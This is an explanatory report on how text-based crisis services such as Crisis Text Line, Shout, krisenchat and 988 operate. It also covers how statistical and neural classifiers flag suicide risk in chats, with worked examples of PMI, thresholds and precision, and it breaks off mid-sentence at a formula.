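# Lessons from text-based crisis services for detecting and responding to risk in chat

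## How a text crisis service works

A text crisis service lets a person in distress exchange written messages with a trained counselor, by text message, through a messaging app or in a chat window on a website. The counselor is often a volunteer working under professional staff. The services are free and run day and night. People who contact them are called texters, whichever channel they use. Texters write about exam stress, loneliness, abuse, grief and much else, and suicide is a common subject.

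Since 2013 the services have stored millions of these conversations. Researchers study them to learn which words are associated with danger and which replies seem to help, and the services use them to build software that finds the most urgent texters sooner. People who work on AI chatbots are now interested in the conversations too, because people in distress also write to chatbots. Pougin (2026) reports in *Zwischen Chat und Beziehung* that some young people tell counselors at the German service krisenchat that they regularly talk with chatbots when they are lonely or want relationship advice.

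### The main services

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, opened in 2013. Its volunteers took 1.5 million conversations in 2025, and suicide came up in more than one in four of them, according to its home page, *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support*. Since opening, it has taken over 11 million conversations in the United States and 16 million worldwide. Its *Annual Trends* shows more US contacts in 2025 than in any earlier year.

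The charity Mental Health Innovations launched Shout, modelled on Crisis Text Line, in the UK in May 2019 after a year-long pilot. It reports that Shout has since held more than three million conversations with over a million people, and holds between 1,500 and 2,000 a day. In Canada, Kids Help Phone serves young people by phone and text. It held more than 273,000 text conversations in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and has over 1,500 active volunteers, according to its *Rise in Overnight Demand for Mental Health Support* (2026).

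krisenchat serves people up to the age of 25 in Germany, by WhatsApp or text message. It differs from the volunteer services in one important respect: all its counselors, paid or unpaid, are professionals in psychosocial work. Pougin, who heads its counseling department, gives no figure for its volume.

The American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centers that share one national number. People mostly call it, but texting has grown fastest. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Suicide Prevention* (2026), monthly texts rose from 33,279 in July 2022 to 119,747 in September 2025, and the network also received 92,936 chats that September. From its launch in July 2022 to March 2026, it received 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). These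 figures may overlap with Crisis Text Line's, because a Crisis Text Line staff member wrote in an online meeting in May 2023 that the service was a backup center for 988 (Crisis Now, *Crisis Jam Chat Transcript*, 2023).

### From the first message to the closing survey

A conversation starts when the texter sends a word such as HOME or SHOUT to a short number. Crisis Text Line first sends two automatic messages that tell the texter a counselor is coming, ask what is on their mind and link to the terms of service (*Text EMPATHY to 741741 to reach a Crisis Counselor*). Shout sends four before a volunteer joins. Crisis Text Line treats the link as the point of consent. Its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that texters must agree to the privacy policy to use the service, but people disagree about whether a link sent at such a moment can secure real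 consent.

The 988 line adds a few steps before the conversation starts. Texters pick a service from a menu, and people who use the website chat fill in a short survey that asks for their zip code. Harvard Health's *What to Do in a Mental Health Crisis* says texters should expect a survey too. The network then looks for a center in the person's state, using the zip code for chats and the phone's area code for texts. Someone who has moved but kept an old number can therefore reach counselors who don't know what help is available nearby. The network plans to route texts by approximate location starting in April 2027.

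A texter joins the queue by replying to the automatic prompts, and these replies become the opening messages of the conversation. Crisis Text Line and Shout can't receive messages longer than 160 characters, so texters have to send longer accounts in pieces. Counselors see the waiting conversations and choose one. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied 80,885 conversations from one texting service in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* and found that counselors picked the topmost conversation about 60% of the time. Software can also attach a priority flag, which moves a texter up the queue.

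Crisis Text Line and Shout both give five minutes as the usual or intended wait, with longer waits at busy times. If no local counselor answers a text or chat to 988 within five minutes, it goes to a national backup center. The monthly average wait for texts to 988 has still ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, while the average for calls stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, measures waits from when the person chooses a service, so these averages leave out the time spent on the menu.

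Once a counselor has taken the conversation, it follows a planned course. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, set out the six stages that Shout teaches its volunteers:

0. Initialise: greetings and the automatic messages.
1. Build rapport: the volunteer listens actively and makes good contact.
2. Explore: the volunteer finds out what the crisis is and assesses the risk.
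3. Identify goal: the two clarify what support the texter needs.
4. Problem-solve: they look at what the texter can already draw on and make a plan of action.
5. End the conversation: they go over the plan, and the volunteer closes warmly.

Conversations usually last 15 to 45 minutes on Crisis Text Line and 45 to 60 minutes on Shout, according to the services. The Shout data that Liu and colleagues analyzed contained 271,445 conversations and about 10.8 million messages, or about 40 messages per conversation.

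The second stage determines the response if suicide is in question. According to Crisis Text Line (2020), its counselors always ask about four things: thoughts of suicide, a plan, the means to carry it out, and a timeframe. A texter who has all four, with a timeframe that is soon, meets the definition of imminent risk. A texter who has frequent thoughts of suicide but no plan does not, however great their distress.

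Sources differ on how close the timeframe must be for risk to count as imminent. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* sets it at 24 hours or less. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives 48 hours, and describes counselors who ask about thoughts, plans, means and timeframe in that order. Some services have no such formula. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, found no firm consensus on what "imminent" meant, and staff supplied their own definitions, typically a plan within some specific time. Services that publish rates of imminent risk may therefore use different definitions.

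A supervisor follows the volunteer's work on the same platform. Shout's supervisors have a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience of crisis work, according to its *FAQ*, while its volunteers have done 25 hours of online training. If a texter is at imminent risk, the volunteer first tries to make a safety plan with them, a personal and practical plan for staying safe when the thoughts return. If that fails, a clinician may pass the texter's details to the police or ambulance service. This is emergency dispatch, which Crisis Text Line calls "active rescue". The volunteer does not make this decision, and at Shout cannot see the texter's telephone number. krisenchat divides the work similarly. Its counselors can turn to an on-call team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers at any hour, according to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*.

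Text crisis services rarely call emergency services. Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away* reports that by the end of April 2024, Shout had held almost 2.5 million conversations, made more than 38,000 safety plans and called emergency services nearly 33,000 times. That is about 13 calls to emergency services per thousand conversations. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate below 1% for Crisis Text Line.

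Most conversations end with the plan of action and a goodbye. Shout does not allow volunteers to close a conversation while a life is at imminent risk. After five full conversations in 48 hours, or 20 in 60 days, it limits a texter to one every 48 hours.

After the conversation, the counselor fills in a short report on the main issues and any suicide risk, and the texter receives an optional survey. The survey is often the only evidence of how the texter felt afterwards, but most people ignore it. Texters completed it for 13.75% of the Shout conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, and Althoff and colleagues had answers for 19.2% of the conversations in their data. The counselor's report can also be incomplete. A fifth of the conversations in Althoff and colleagues' data had no main issue recorded, partly because some broke off before the texter had named one.

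### What text changes

A text counselor has only the words and the times at which they arrived, without the crying, slurred speech or other people in the room that a telephone counselor can hear. Texters cannot hear the counselor either, but many of them see this as an advantage. Former users of Shout told the Imperial College London team that they could write freely, without shame, because they saw no change of expression and heard no change of tone. Nobody at home could overhear them either, which matters most to a child or a partner living with an abuser. The young adults whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed valued the chance to reread and edit a message before sending it. An edited message may be clearer to the counselor, but it no longer shows the texter's hesitations.

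A volunteer can't tell from the screen whether a texter who has gone quiet is composing a long answer, talking to a parent, asleep, gone for good or in danger. Shout volunteers check in after a few minutes of silence and may then close the conversation. Many texters find this abrupt because they are used to messaging friends on and off all day. One complained of returning after about 20 minutes to find that the volunteer had closed the conversation. Shout's *Case study 1* found that in such complaints, volunteers had often mentioned the time limit only at the end. Shout now encourages them to explain it at the start.

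Texters also can't tell why a counselor has paused. Often the counselor is answering someone else, because text counselors, unlike phone counselors, can hold several conversations at once. In Althoff and colleagues' data, the average was just under two. Handling conversations simultaneously shortens the queue, but each one takes longer than a call. At Kids Help Phone, text conversations average 50 minutes and calls average 27, according to Charity Intelligence, a Canadian charity analyst. Officials told GAO that long conversations are one reason waits at 988 are longer and less steady for text and chat than for calls.

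A texter can easily leave a conversation by sending STOP or just not replying. One person interviewed by LaForge and colleagues liked being able to do this "without feeling guilty for hanging up". krisenchat lets its users break off a conversation and resume it when they choose. Leaving before the conversation has come to a close is called disengagement. It makes the data harder to learn from, because the transcript ends the same way whether the texter felt better or gave up in frustration.

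Finally, a text service has a complete written record as soon as a conversation ends, whereas a telephone line has to record and transcribe its calls to get one. Texters can reread the advice they received, supervisors can see exactly what a volunteer wrote, and researchers can study hundreds of thousands of conversations at a time. The record also contains very personal disclosures made in a crisis. Texters can have it erased by sending DELETE to Crisis Text Line or LOOFAH to Shout, the two large volunteer services.

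### False alarms and misses

When more people are waiting than counselors are free, a service has reason to identify high-risk texters from their opening messages alone. Any method of doing this produces both false alarms and misses. Crisis Text Line's first system, in 2013, flagged conversations whose opening messages contained any of 50 listed words. It raised a false alarm over "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" because of the word "suicidal", and it missed a texter who was already on the way to a dangerous place but used none of the listed words.

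A table of counts shows how often a system makes each mistake. The numbers here are invented, for 10,000 conversations.

| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 (false alarms) | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are high-risk, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of high-risk conversations that the system flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are truly high-risk, here 180 of 670, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

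Precision is low mostly because few conversations are high-risk. The software wrongly flags only 5% of the conversations that are not high-risk, but there are 9,800 of those. If 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations were high-risk and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 1,800 of them, along with 400 of the other 8,000, and precision would rise to 82%. Precision at one service is therefore a poor guide to precision at another with a different mix of texters.

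The base rate depends on what counts as "truly" high-risk. Suicide comes up in more than a quarter of Crisis Text Line's conversations, but fewer than one in a hundred lead to an emergency response. When Crisis Text Line replaced its word list with a statistical model, it treated counselors' reports as the truth, so a texter who was in danger but never told the counselor would count as not high-risk.

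## Finding the words and phrases that signal danger

Staff at Crisis Text Line chose the 50 words on its first list mostly by instinct. The list included "die", "cut" and "suicide", and a single match moved a texter to the top of the queue.

The program checked each word on its own, so it ignored the "not" in "not suicidal". It also flagged a texter who was grieving for a friend lost to suicide, and missed one who wanted to "take my life", because those three words are harmless on their own. Adding "bridge" to the list would have caught the texter who wrote about walking towards one, but it would also have caused more false alarms, since people mention bridges for many reasons.

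### Scoring words by their association with risk

By July 2017 the service had replaced the list with a statistical model. Its staff first tried several standard methods of classifying text, but most ready-made tools relied on formal language, and texters write informally. They then built their own system around pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

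PMI(word, class) = log₂[P(word, class) / (P(word) × P(class))]

Here the class is "high-risk conversations". P(word) is the share of all conversations that contain the word, P(class) is the share that are high-risk (the base rate), and P(word, class) is the share that both contain the word and are high-risk. The fraction equals the share of high-risk conversations among those containing the word, divided by the base rate. If a word has nothing to do with risk, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A word that is more common in high-risk conversations has a positive PMI, and the fraction doubles with each extra point.

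Crisis Text Line calculated PMI for single words and short word sequences, so "not suicidal" could have a different score from "suicidal". It took these words and phrases from the opening messages of conversations that counselors had reported as high-risk. SPRC's *AI Figured out the Word People Text* (2017), a news item from an American suicide prevention center, reports that the service had analyzed 22 million messages and put 9,000 words and word combinations into its algorithm. Crisis Text Line has not explained how the model combined the scores when a message contained several of these words or phrases.

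The service tested the model on more than 45,000 new conversations. Compared with the 50-word list, it raised 52% fewer false alarms and had a 13% lower miss rate. The improvement was much smaller for misses, which are the more dangerous mistake. Both figures are relative, and the service did not publish the underlying rates. If the list had missed 30 of every 100 high-risk texters, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave about 26. The service also reported an accuracy of 90.2%, but accuracy means little when few conversations are high-risk. If 2% were high-risk, a program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time.

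To see which words PMI scores highly, suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are high-risk, a base rate of 2%. The word "suicide" occurs in 10,000 conversations and the name of one medicine in 200.

| | "Suicide" | Medicine's name |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing it | 10,000 | 200 |
| High-risk conversations among them | 600 | 48 |
| Precision | 6% | 24% |
| Precision compared with the base rate | 3 times | 12 times |
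| PMI | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 2.4% |

For "suicide", the calculation is 0.006 / (0.1 × 0.02) = 3, and log₂ 3 is 1.58. The medicine's name is by far the stronger marker, but only 48 of the 2,000 high-risk texters use it, while 600 use "suicide". A system built on strong markers therefore needs thousands of them. Even the strong marker is usually a false alarm, because 152 of the 200 texters who name the medicine are not at high risk and may just have a headache.

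PMI is also unreliable for very rare words. If a misspelled name occurred in only two conversations and both happened to be high-risk, its ratio would be 50 and its PMI 5.64, the highest score possible at this base rate. To avoid this, researchers often exclude words that fall below a minimum count.

### Medicines, bridges and the crying emoji

Crisis Text Line's best-known finding is that some everyday words are more alarming than "suicide". The claim reached the public mostly through interviews. In the earliest version found, from March 2017, Nancy Lublin, the service's founder and chief executive at the time, talked to Wollner (2017) about the names of common painkillers (*To: Anyone. Help Me*). NPR's *Saving Lives Via Text Message* (2017) repeated the claim that November. In December the service's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, added "bridge" in Scientific American's *AI Algorithms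 to Prevent Suicide Gain Traction*. The service's own report, *Everybody Hurts* (2020), and a press release from Crisis Text Line (2020) added emoji. News coverage followed, including *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI*, an article carried by The Living Library.

These versions differ in the multiple they give, in what they compare the marker with, and in what the marker is supposed to predict.

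| Version | Marker | Multiple | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wollner, March 2017 | Names of painkillers | 16 | "Suicide" | A call to 911 |
| NPR, November 2017 | Name of one painkiller | 16 | "Suicide" | An attempt within 24 hours |
| Scientific American, December 2017 | Name of one painkiller; "bridge" | None | "Suicide" | Suicidal thoughts |
| Crisis Text Line, 2020 report | Pill emoji; crying emoji | 4.4; 1.6 | Not stated | A life-threatening situation |
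| Crisis Text Line, 2020 press release | Pill emoji; crying emoji | 4.4; 1.4 | Not stated | A life-threatening situation |
| The Living Library | Pill emoji; medicine names and a dose | 4.4; 2 to 3 | "Suicide" | A life-threatening situation; a call for emergency help |

Lublin's original version is more believable than NPR's, because a text service knows when it has called 911 but seldom learns what a texter did the next day. But her version describes what the service did, which depends on more than how much danger the texter was in. A texter who names a medicine may have taken it already, in which case the counselor has little choice but to get help. The word would then be a sign of an emergency in progress rather than a prediction of one, though it would still be useful for ordering a queue.

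In 2017, medicine names were reported to be 16 times as likely as the word "suicide" to involve a call for emergency help, but by 2020 the figure was only two to three times. The two lists of names differed, and the data had grown from about 30 million messages to 129 million. The 2017 figure may also have been based on few conversations. None of these accounts gives the counts, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

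The missing comparison matters most for the crying emoji. Less than 1% of all conversations end in an emergency call, so if the multiple of 1.6 is relative to the average conversation, fewer than 2 in 100 conversations with a crying emoji ended that way, and the emoji is a weak marker. If the multiple is relative to conversations containing "suicide", the rate is higher, but nobody outside the service can calculate it. The invented example above has the same ambiguity. Conversations containing the medicine's name are 12 times as likely to end in an emergency call as the average conversation, but only 4 times as likely as those containing "suicide", and either number would be accurate in a press release.

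"Bridge" appears again in the 2020 report, in a word cloud that sizes each word by how likely a conversation containing it was to end in an emergency call, but the report gives no figure for it. The word's link to emergency calls may come partly from the service's own publicity. From November 2016, signs in a parking lot at one American bridge gave the service's number, and Wollner reports that by the following March counselors had held 67 conversations involving that bridge. That is a tiny share of the total, but a rare word's score can depend on a few dozen conversations.

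Scientific American also reported that people who are contemplating suicide rarely use the word, but this doesn't follow from the word being a weaker marker of risk. In the invented example, "suicide" has a quarter of the medicine's precision but occurs in more than twelve times as many high-risk conversations.

### The "99 percent match"

Lublin made another much-repeated claim in a 2015 TED talk, quoted at length in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025). She said that if a texter used the words "numbs" and "sleeve", there was a "99 percent match for cutting", and that another pair of words was a 99 percent match for substance abuse. The matches concerned the subject of the conversation, not its urgency. They were meant to put a prompt on the counselor's screen, such as a question to try or the addresses of nearby drug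 clinics.

Lublin did not say what the percentage measured. The natural reading is precision, meaning that 99% of the conversations containing both words were about cutting. That is plausible for a common subject like self-harm, which came up in 11% of the service's conversations up to 2019. To reach 99%, conversations containing the words would need to be nine times as likely as average to involve self-harm. For an outcome that occurs in under 1% of conversations, such as a call to 911, they would need to be about a hundred times as likely as average. Even Lublin's figure of 16 times "suicide" may fall well short of that. The claim also leaves out sensitivity, and few people who write about cutting will use both "numbs" and "sleeve".

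The service did have a published research project on detecting subjects at the time. *Real-time Topic Models for Crisis Counseling* (Dinakar, Chaney and colleagues, 2014) describes a topic model built from the service's first six months of messages. The model treats each conversation as a mixture of subjects, and each subject as a set of words with different probabilities. Psychologists hand-coded 500 conversations to draw up a first list of subjects, and experts then corrected the model's labels and named its topics. Each word in a new message added some weight to the subjects it was associated with. A follow-up paper co-written by Filbin, *Mixed-Initiative Real-Time Topic Modeling & Visualization for Crisis Counseling* (Dinakar, Chen and colleagues, 2015), explains that this grouped words as different as "doc" and "shrink" under one subject.

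In the 2014 paper, seven people with counselor training tried a prototype and answered survey questions about it. The paper reports no accuracy figure, 99% or otherwise. The testers found the prototype useful for summarizing conversations, but wanted suicide risk to stand out on the screen even when it was a small part of the conversation. If a texter sent forty messages about a breakup and one about a plan to die, a display of the main subjects would show the breakup and not the plan. Dinakar and colleagues suggested modeling risk separately.

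### Features beyond single words

Later studies looked for broader writing habits, which a texter can show without using any particular alarming word. For *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (2025), Thomas, Lucht and colleagues studied 1,348 sessions with krisenchat users aged 14 to 25, from late 2021 to April 2022. Three trained raters labeled each session using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical scale, and settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the sessions into three groups: no suicidal thoughts; a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide; and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers thinking about a method, setting a date, or preparing for or making an attempt.

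The team trained a neural classifier on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337. They then used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to find which parts of the text influenced its predictions. The technique adds a word to many combinations of the other words and averages the change in the prediction. Sessions in the middle group stood out for self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, a focus on problems and expressions of isolation. Sessions in the advanced group had similar features, along with absolutist language (words such as "always", "never" and "completely") and frequent references to lethal methods and injuries.

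The finding about methods is partly circular, because the raters put a session in the advanced group when the young person was considering a specific method. Absolutist language is the more interesting result, since it plays no part in the definition. But the researchers do not report how much more common it was, and they illustrated their findings with made-up sessions to protect privacy. The classifier also read whole sessions. In one illustration, it classified the writer as not suicidal based on calmer statements in the second half, which a texter waiting in the queue would not yet have written. The features describe how young people write over a session of up to two hours, so they may be less visible in the first two messages.

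Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats*, started from psychological theory instead. They studied 17,654 chats from 2017 to 2021 at Sahar, an Israeli online service for people in distress. Sahar's volunteers had labeled 17% of the chats as suicidal, meaning the texter expressed thoughts of actively ending their life, with or without a plan. Three clinical psychologists checked 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

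The researchers wrote a lexicon of Hebrew phrases in 20 categories, such as hopelessness, loneliness and bullying. They took the phrases from theories of suicide, clinical questionnaires and 200 of the chats labeled suicidal. They kept only factors that came up at least 500 times in the data and calculated an odds ratio for each, adjusted for age and sex. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds that a chat is suicidal are twice as high when the factor is present, so odds of 17 to 83 (17 chats in 100) would become 34 to 83 (about 29 in 100).

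| Factor in the texter's language | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 2.08 |
| Past suicide attempts | 1.72 |
| Self-harm | 1.45 |
| Thwarted belongingness (feeling shut out by others) | 1.35 |
| Depressive symptoms | 1.06 |
| Bullying | 0.81 |
| LGBTQ identity | 0.79 |

Hopelessness was also the strongest factor in the first fifth of the chat, with an odds ratio of 2.73. The odds ratio for past attempts was 2.53, so both features could help with triage. Sadness distinguished the groups much less, probably because most people who write to a crisis service are sad. Loneliness had no statistically significant association, although feeling that nobody cares did. Adding the lexicon to a neural classifier raised the classifier's sensitivity from 73% to 78%.

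Some of these associations are probably overstated. The category for past attempts includes "kill myself", which people also write when they are having the current suicidal thoughts that the label records. Taking phrases from suicidal chats in the same data would also inflate the figures. The result for hopelessness is harder to dismiss, because phrases like "future is dark" do not mention death.

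The low figures for bullying and LGBTQ identity need not contradict earlier research linking both to a higher risk of suicide. That research compares people with the general population, while this study compares them with others who contacted a crisis service. Grimland and colleagues suggest that these texters had come for help with bullying or identity and so did not bring up suicide. Both associations were significant only later in the chat, from 60% of the way through for LGBTQ identity and 80% for bullying. Moving such texters down the queue on this evidence would be a bad mistake.

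### Why markers age and differ between services

Which words signal danger depends on who is writing and when. In the 2020 cloud, "vampire", "looney" and "11:11" appeared among the words associated with emergency calls. In Business Insider's *The unexpected red-flag words and emojis suicide counselors look for*, Filbin said that knowing these words were associated with risk mattered more than knowing why texters used them. That is true for sorting today's queue, but if nobody knows why "vampire" was a marker, nobody can tell when it will stop being one. It could have come from a song, a game or a joke that teenagers have since forgotten. In 2014, Dinakar and colleagues had already listed evolving vocabulary among the problems that still needed study.

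The mix of texters changes, as their slang does. When a service advertises in schools or signs up a new partner, it hears from different people, and the base rate and the usual meaning of a word can both shift. In 2017 about three-quarters of Crisis Text Line's texters were under 25, according to NPR. A word list learned from them may work poorly for a 70-year-old widower. The NPR article also describes a veteran with marriage problems who wrote that he wanted to "disappear". A counselor recognized the danger, asked about suicide, and learned that the man was at immediate risk.

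Gender can have a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues warn that their sample was not balanced by gender, so their features may lean towards the way girls and young women express suicidal thoughts. They also did not analyze emoticons, which convey much of the emotion in young people's messages.

A marker that works in one country can fail in another, even when the language is the same. Americans call a common painkiller acetaminophen and Britons call it paracetamol, so searching for the American name would find hardly anyone on Shout. Markers also depend on religion and local attitudes. In her TED talk, Lublin listed words that suggested a texter was questioning whether they were gay, including "Mormon". That word can only work as a marker where many texters grow up in or near the Mormon church.

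Translating a list of warning phrases into another language is not enough. Hebrew verbs change with the gender of the speaker, so a single English phrase can need two entries in a Hebrew lexicon. Grimland and colleagues caution that their results may apply only to Israeli users. In German, "Schluss machen" usually means to break up with someone, but it can also mean to end one's life, and only the rest of the message shows which is meant. The krisenchat classifier gave little weight to a misspelled form of the phrase in a made-up session about a breakup. The researchers first present this as a sign that the model can handle typing errors, but later concede that it does not fully capture misspelled words.

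Crisis Text Line faced the same question when it began to expand abroad. In *Detecting Crisis*, a post about the neural model that succeeded PMI, it asked how to make the model respond to culturally specific words and phrases, and promised updates. A service that opens in a new language has to collect and label its own conversations before it can learn which words and phrases signal danger. Until it has enough labeled conversations, it must start with words that people choose by judgment, much as Crisis Text Line did in 2013.

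## Building and testing a risk classifier

Once a service has enough labeled conversations, it can use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new conversations into high-risk and other. Its builders must choose which label it learns, how much of the conversation it reads, what kind of model it uses and what minimum score triggers a flag. The label matters most, because the program learns to reproduce it and every later test measures success against it.

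### Choosing the label

Crisis Text Line has described training its models with two labels. In a statement reproduced by Best Practice AI, a website about uses of AI, the service said it trained an algorithm on what texters say at the start of conversations that end in an "active rescue", its term for emergency dispatch. The neural model that replaced PMI used a broader label, the "Suicide" tag that counselors choose in their report after a conversation.

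Emergency dispatch is a definite, recorded event, but fewer than one conversation in a hundred leads to it. Dispatch also depends on how the conversation went, so a texter in grave danger who agrees to a safety plan counts as a negative example, even if their first messages were as alarming as those of someone who refused. The "Suicide" tag gives the model many more examples, but it groups people with passing thoughts of suicide with people who have a plan.

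Some services ask counselors for a graded risk rating. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) studied 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis app used in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. Its counselors, who are clinical social workers, had rated 85.3% of the conversations low-risk, 9.25% moderate and 3.47% high, and had made an emergency referral in 1.95%. The researchers merged the top three groups into one "higher risk" label because each was small. Of the 879 conversations in the merged group, 554 were moderate-risk and 117 were emergency referrals, so a model could score well on this label and still miss many of the emergencies.

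A counselor's rating depends on what the texter disclosed, what the counselor noticed and what the counselor remembered to write down. To see how much this mattered, four reviewers reread the test conversations on which SafeUT's counselors and the neural model disagreed. The counselor had rated the risk higher than the model in 32 of them, and the reviewers sided with the model in 15 of those. The model had rated the risk higher in another 33. The paper's table reports that the reviewers sided with the model in 13 of these, but its text implies about 20.

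By either count, many of the model's apparent errors were cases where the label itself was doubtful. But the reviewers did not reread the conversations where the model and the counselor agreed, and in some of those the two may have missed the same danger. Counselors could also see a texter's earlier use of the app, so they may have based some ratings on information that wasn't in the transcript.

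Risk records can conflict even when operators use a structured questionnaire. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, used answers that operators at Lebanon's national helpline had recorded on the Columbia scale. They found more than one record for 171 calls, and the records for 17 of those calls contradicted each other about suicidal thoughts.

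Expert ratings made afterwards avoid the distractions of a live shift, but they take time, so the samples are small. Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024), in *PsyGUARD*, built a much larger set by training three psychology students to label 14,800 short Chinese texts from social media and counseling dialogues. They used 11 categories, including passive thoughts, active thoughts, a plan, preparation and an attempt. The students agreed only moderately in the pilot rounds, with a kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, but kappa rose above 0.7 after the team revised the categories. Suicidal thoughts or acts made up 20.7% of the labels, but only 22 of 15,010 labels were for preparation, which is too few for a model to learn much from.

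None of these labels shows what the person did later, which services seldom learn. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) is an exception. Its model used recordings of calls to Chinese hotlines, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was only 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the hotlines' manual scale. Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and concluded that machine learning predicts suicidal behavior too poorly for screening or for choosing whom to help first, according to Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025). The task is easier for a classifier trained on counselors' tags because the evidence is usually in the conversation, so a high score does not mean that it can predict an attempt.

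### Opening messages or the whole exchange

A classifier that orders the queue can use only what the texter wrote before a counselor joined. Crisis Text Line told Caring Magazine that it could identify over 80% of texters with suicidal thoughts from their first three messages. Its neural ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, also used only the opening messages. The service, which had 65 million messages by then, reported that the ensemble identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk.

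The 86% figure is a sensitivity, the share of texters at severe imminent risk whom the model identified. Crisis Text Line did not report precision with it, so outsiders can't tell how many other texters the model moved up the queue. The model had also learned from the "Suicide" tag, which covers a much larger group. Flagging every texter who mentioned suicide might also find most of those at severe imminent risk, but it would flag more than a quarter of all conversations.

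The full exchange contains far more evidence, and a program that reads it can alert a counselor partway through or check the counselor's report afterwards. Broadbent and colleagues calculated their model's risk score after each message in three conversations. In one, the score jumped when the texter wrote of wanting to kill themselves. It also rose when a distressed texter stopped replying. Crisis Text Line forecast that such a model would detect suicide risk five to ten minutes sooner than a counselor could.

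High scores on full conversations can mislead because the transcript, unlike a texter's first two messages, includes the counselor's side. If the counselor starts a safety plan or mentions an outreach team, those words reveal the counselor's judgment, which is the label the model is meant to predict. The overlap is probably greater in the Lebanese study, where operators go through the Columbia scale during the call, so a transcript can contain the questions and answers that produced its label.

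### Comparing models

Broadbent and colleagues trained two models on the same SafeUT conversations. The simpler one used tf-idf, which gives a word or word pair more weight if it is frequent in one conversation and rare in the others. A logistic regression then converted these weights into a probability of higher risk. The other was a neural network built on RoBERTa, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. Before training it on the risk labels, the researchers trained it further on 120,000 SafeUT conversations to adapt it to the way people write there.

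The neural network found 62% of the higher-risk conversations, with a precision of 60%. The simpler model found 40%, with a precision of 76%. Much of the gap in sensitivity comes from where each model's threshold fell. With a lower threshold, the simpler model would have found more of the higher-risk conversations and raised more false alarms. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen higher-risk conversation above a randomly chosen lower-risk one, and it was 0.904 for the neural network and 0.882 for the simpler model.

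Xu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting suicide risk using knowledge-aware natural language processing and counseling service data*, gave their model expert knowledge as well as examples. Mental health specialists built a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the relations between them, which the model used to analyze whole conversations from a text counseling service. Broadbent and colleagues object that it is hard to check whether such a graph is complete, and that experts might have to rebuild it for another language or culture. A model that learns only from data needs new labeled conversations instead, which a new service doesn't have. The 2021 model had the higher sensitivity, 87% against 62%, but the two studies used different conversations and different labels, so this comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

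### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise a flag. With a lower threshold, more people in danger are found, but there are also more false alarms. Choosing the threshold, even by calculation, requires a judgment about how much worse it is to miss someone in danger than to raise a false alarm.

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searched patients' messages to clinicians at Cerebral, an American online mental health company, for possible suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence. Six clinicians, managers and data scientists each said how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss, and after discussion the group settled on 20.

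If a service treats missing a crisis as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio sets the threshold for flagging messages. For a message with probability p of being a crisis, the expected loss is 20p from ignoring it and 1 − p from flagging it. Flagging is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/21, or about 0.048. With that weighting, a reviewer should look at a message even if it has only a 5% chance of being a crisis.

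The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated, so that about 5 in 100 messages with a score of 0.05 are crises. This model was trained on messages of which nearly a third were crises, while in daily use fewer than 1% were. The team instead searched its own data for the threshold with the lowest total penalty for errors, and used 0.01.

### Why precision falls when crises are rare

The threshold determines both sensitivity and specificity, the share of conversations without high risk that the system leaves unflagged. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of conversations that are high risk. Swaminathan and colleagues cite results for the 2021 Xu model, which found 87.0% of crisis cases with a precision of 64.9% and left 94.2% of the other cases unflagged. Together, these figures imply a base rate of about 11%.

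The formula is:

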